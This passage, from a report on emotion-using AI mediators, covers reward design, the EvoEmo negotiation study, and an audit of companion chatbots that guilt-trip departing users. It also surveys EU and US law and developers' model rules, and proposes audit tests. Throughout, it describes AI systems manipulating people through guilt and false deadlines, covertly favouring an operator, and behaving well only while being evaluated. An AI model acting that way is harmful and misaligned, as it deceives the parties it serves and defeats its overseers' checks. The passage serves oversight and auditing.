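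If the operator rewards the total value of the deals, the second version does best. The two parties' averages add up to 74 points, compared with 59 and 49 for the other versions. But a deal can have a higher total and still be unfair, since 90 points for the seller and nothing for the buyer adds up to more than 40 for each. Rewarding the lower of the two averages avoids this problem, and the second version still does best. Sellers do better on average with the first version, however, so a shop that paid for the mediator would have a reason to prefer it.

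Value is also the hardest of these to measure. The parties may misstate what they want, and a party who walks out may still get something. For example, a buyer who saved a copy of the listing might get the full $75 back from their card company.

None of these rewards rules out dishonesty. A false deadline that led to a good trade would earn a high score even under the value reward, so the operator has to forbid such tactics separately.

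### Evolving a buyer's emotions

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what can happen when developers optimise emotion for one side's benefit in a negotiation. AI buyers haggled with AI sellers over 20 items, such as furniture and vehicles, priced from $50 to $5,000. Each buyer had an emotional policy, which consisted of a planned sequence of moods from a list of seven, including anger, sadness and happiness, and the probability of moving from each mood to another.

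The researchers improved the policies by a process modelled on evolution. They started with random policies and scored each one on simulated negotiations. They then kept the best, combined parts of the successful ones, made some random changes and repeated the process. The score for a negotiation that ended in a deal was

R = α · b / e

where b is the buyer's saving as a share of the seller's first price, e is the number of rounds and α is a constant. If there was no deal, the score was zero. A 30% saving in six rounds therefore scored twice as much as the same saving in twelve. The seller's profit did not count at all.

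After one iteration, buyers saved 11.4% on average and 90% of the negotiations ended in a deal. After five iterations, they saved 41.7% and every negotiation ended in a deal, in 6.0 rounds instead of 9.5. Buyers who stayed angry or sad throughout often saved more than buyers with no emotional instructions, but their talks failed more often. The evolved policies increased savings without making talks fail more often.

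When Long and colleagues used a reward formula that subtracted the number of rounds instead of dividing by it, the buyers saved about the same amount but took 7.5 rounds instead of 5.8.

No human took part in these negotiations. Both sides also had instructions to strongly consider accepting or meeting halfway once their prices were within $10 of each other, which made deals easier to reach. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the method in legal disputes, and leave for future work the question of whether evolved policies become deceptive.

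### When users say goodbye

There is evidence about humans from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user on six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six emotional tactics:

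- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user would miss
- implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as in "I exist solely for you"
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye
- acting as if the user couldn't leave without permission, for example by pretending to grab their arm

The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, used none of these tactics. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation and had no paid extras at the time of the study. This fits the idea that an operator's business model affects how its chatbot uses emotion, but one app is weak evidence. The audit also doesn't show whether any company designed these replies deliberately.

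De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 15.9 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 97.8 seconds, about six times as long. The other tactics kept them for between 42 and 63 seconds.

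Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages in reply to the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The tactics can also drive customers away, because in a later experiment they made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app.

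### When a mediator comes close

Neither result transfers directly to a neutral mediator. The buyers in *EvoEmo* were supposed to outbargain the seller, whereas a mediator has no side. Companion apps earn money from the time people spend on them, while a mediation service's operator usually saves money when the talks are short.

A mediator is more like a companion app when its reward depends on nobody leaving. A seller who types "I'm done here" is saying goodbye, as a companion app's user might, and a mediator trained to maximise settlements could learn to reply, "You're leaving already? The buyer was just starting to trust you." The line about trust only makes the seller feel guilty. The mediator could legitimately remind the seller once of the offer they are about to turn down, because that gives them something to weigh up.

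A platform with money at stake comes closer to *EvoEmo*. Suppose the marketplace promises to refund buyers whenever a shop won't. Every dollar the buyer gives up may then save the marketplace a dollar. If the marketplace rewards its mediator for keeping refunds low, the mediator is bargaining against the buyer while claiming to be neutral. This is worse than facing an openly hostile negotiator, because the buyer may tell a mediator in private that $40 would be enough. A marketplace that depends on commissions from the shop's sales has a similar conflict of interest, even if it never pays refunds.

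An operator might also let the shop choose the mediator's settings, but a 2020 study suggests this would be risky. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues let people decide which tactics an AI agent could use when negotiating for them. After facing a tough negotiator, people were much more willing to have their agent lie and manipulate emotions. A shop owner who has spent the week arguing with angry customers might likewise choose harsher settings.

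### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the bans. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The ban on manipulation applies only if four conditions hold together:

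1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort a person's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person then makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

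An invented deadline that frightens the seller into settling would probably meet the first three conditions. It would probably fail the fourth, because losing $75 or less is unlikely to count as significant harm. The Commission also considers how many people a practice affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible. But it says the effect on each individual must be significant, so a marketplace that tricked 10,000 buyers out of $20 each might escape the ban. A mediator that used the same trick to make a tenant give up their home would be much more likely to violate the ban.

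EU consumer law has no such threshold. It prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices that could change a consumer's decision, even if the loss is small. But it protects consumers, so in the jersey dispute it would help the buyer more than the shop.

The ban on manipulation can apply even if no one intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or because those techniques earn better feedback. A mediator that learned to use false deadlines while training on settlements could be covered. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate steps to prevent harm.

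The ban also excludes lawful persuasion, which the Commission accepts may appeal to emotions. It expects the persuader to be open about the system's aims, give accurate information and leave people free to choose. For example, a company may analyse customers' emotions with their knowledge in order to support them, but secretly detecting when a customer is most likely to accept a higher price counts as manipulation. A mediator that secretly waits until the seller feels guilty before passing on the buyer's demand is closer to the second case. This distinction is similar to the one in the open-influence view, but the Act enforces it only where the harm is significant.

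### Reading emotions at work

A separate ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not require significant harm. The Act limits this ban to work and education because of the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students.

The Commission interprets this ban as covering only inferences of emotion from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, posture or typing rhythm, and not inferences from written words. A system like Hale and Gratch's, which scores the text of each message, could therefore mediate between a supervisor and a subordinate, as long as it did not also judge their anger from how they typed.

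Video meetings are a harder case for anyone who wants to sell workplace mediation, because the Commission's examples of banned systems include one much like an AI mediator. It reads voices and faces in a team's video calls to manage emotional dynamics and prevent conflict.

The ban could affect the jersey dispute if the parties argued by phone. The Commission says a call centre may use voice analysis to detect a customer's anger, but may not track its employees' emotions this way. If an employee of the shop handled the complaint, the mediator could probably analyse the buyer's voice but not the employee's. It would then have more information about one party's feelings than the other's. The simplest way to treat them equally would be to analyse neither voice.

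Outside work and education, biometric emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, and the operator must tell people that it is in use. This duty does not cover systems that analyse only text. A mediator in a text chat must make clear that it is an AI, but this rule doesn't require it to disclose that it rates every message for anger.

### High-risk mediation and the current dates

Some AI mediators may count as high-risk under EU law even if they never try to recognise emotions. The European Union's (2024) list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case. It also covers systems meant for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes mediation.

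A mediator that tells the seller how consumer law applies to the listing might do something similar, but one that only suggests milder wording doesn't seem to. The category therefore fits evaluative mediation better than facilitative. It has little to do with how strongly a system influences emotions, so a mediator that soothes people into bad deals without mentioning the law could fall outside it.

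An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, according to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). An operator would find it awkward to rely on this exception while advertising that its mediator helps people settle. Having a human supervise the system doesn't change its classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them.

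The dates changed this summer. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Slovenian regulator confirms in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay doesn't apply to the duty on systems that interact directly with people. As of December 2026, the position is as follows:

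| Rule | When it applies | Text-only mediator in the jersey dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Since 2 February 2025 | Covered, but the harm is probably too small |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | Since 2 February 2025 | Not covered if it analyses only words |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | Since 2 August 2026 | Covered |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | Since 2 August 2026 | Not covered if it analyses only words |
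| Duties for listed high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 | Possibly covered if it applies the law to the facts |

### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Its main general rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not they involve AI. A false deadline could be deceptive under this law. A practice can also be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The Federal Trade Commission has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so tricking 10,000 buyers out of $20 each is easier to challenge under this law than under the EU's ban.

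States add their own rules. California, for example, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a sale. Neither of these laws specifically requires a mediator to disclose that it is trying to calm someone.

### What AI developers tell their models

Operators usually build their mediator on another company's language model, and that company's rules may limit what the mediator does. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, they should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and they may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. These rules are close to the tests of fit and openness for an AI mediator.

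Under the constitution, operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not have it manipulate users against their own interests, for instance through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. A Claude-based mediator therefore shouldn't invent a deadline, even if an operator instructs it to.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty and human agency both count against manipulating a party. But OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and in mediation people's intentions conflict. The marketplace may want a quick settlement, while the buyer wants $75 and the seller wants an apology. A mediator that followed only the operator's intentions could neglect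 both parties.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but training doesn't guarantee that the models will do so. General rules about manipulation also don't settle how a mediator should treat two people with opposed interests. An operator therefore still needs to check what its mediator does.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor needs the private messages, because a mediator can use them to tell the two parties different things. With both sets of messages, the auditor can look for contradictions, leaked confidences and warnings that only one party received. The operator should also hand over the mediator's instructions, the reward used to train it and the results of any tests used to choose between versions of it. The auditor needs these because a mediator can have instructions to keep refunds low without ever writing anything false.

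Audit logs like these improve accountability but create privacy risks, as *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) points out. The operator could reduce those risks by removing names, limiting how long it keeps the chats and giving only the auditor access. It could still delete its estimates of the parties' moods after the talks, as the specimen disclosure promises, because the auditor could produce new estimates from the chats if necessary.

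To check for equal treatment, the auditor could run simulated disputes in pairs. In the first, the buyer is anxious and gives way easily, while the seller is stubborn. In the second, their temperaments are swapped, but the facts and demands stay the same. If the mediator presses the buyer in the first dispute and the seller in the second, it is targeting whoever is more pliable. If it presses the buyer in both, it probably favours sellers. A fair mediator may still adapt to each party, for instance by giving the anxious one more time, but it shouldn't ask that party for larger concessions.

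Simulations aren't enough by themselves. The Commission warns that an AI system can learn to recognise an evaluation and behave well only until it ends. The auditor should therefore compare the simulation results with a random sample of real disputes.

Finally, the auditor should check results by party, because an operator that reports only its settlement rate could hide that buyers are getting less. It should compare refunds, withdrawn reviews, apologies and walkouts between buyers and sellers, and between first-time users and repeat players, and count how often each group cancels a deal during the cooling-off period.

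These figures need a comparison, because shops may win more often simply when their listings are accurate. The operator could randomly assign some disputes to a version of the mediator that suggests terms without trying to change anyone's emotions. If refunds typically vary by about $30 from one dispute to another, the auditor would need roughly 560 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a $5 difference in the average refund. That is far more than any experiment on AI mediators has included, but a large marketplace could collect them quickly. If calming the parties reduced the average refund by $5 without changing the settlement rate, buyers would be getting a calmer conversation but less money.
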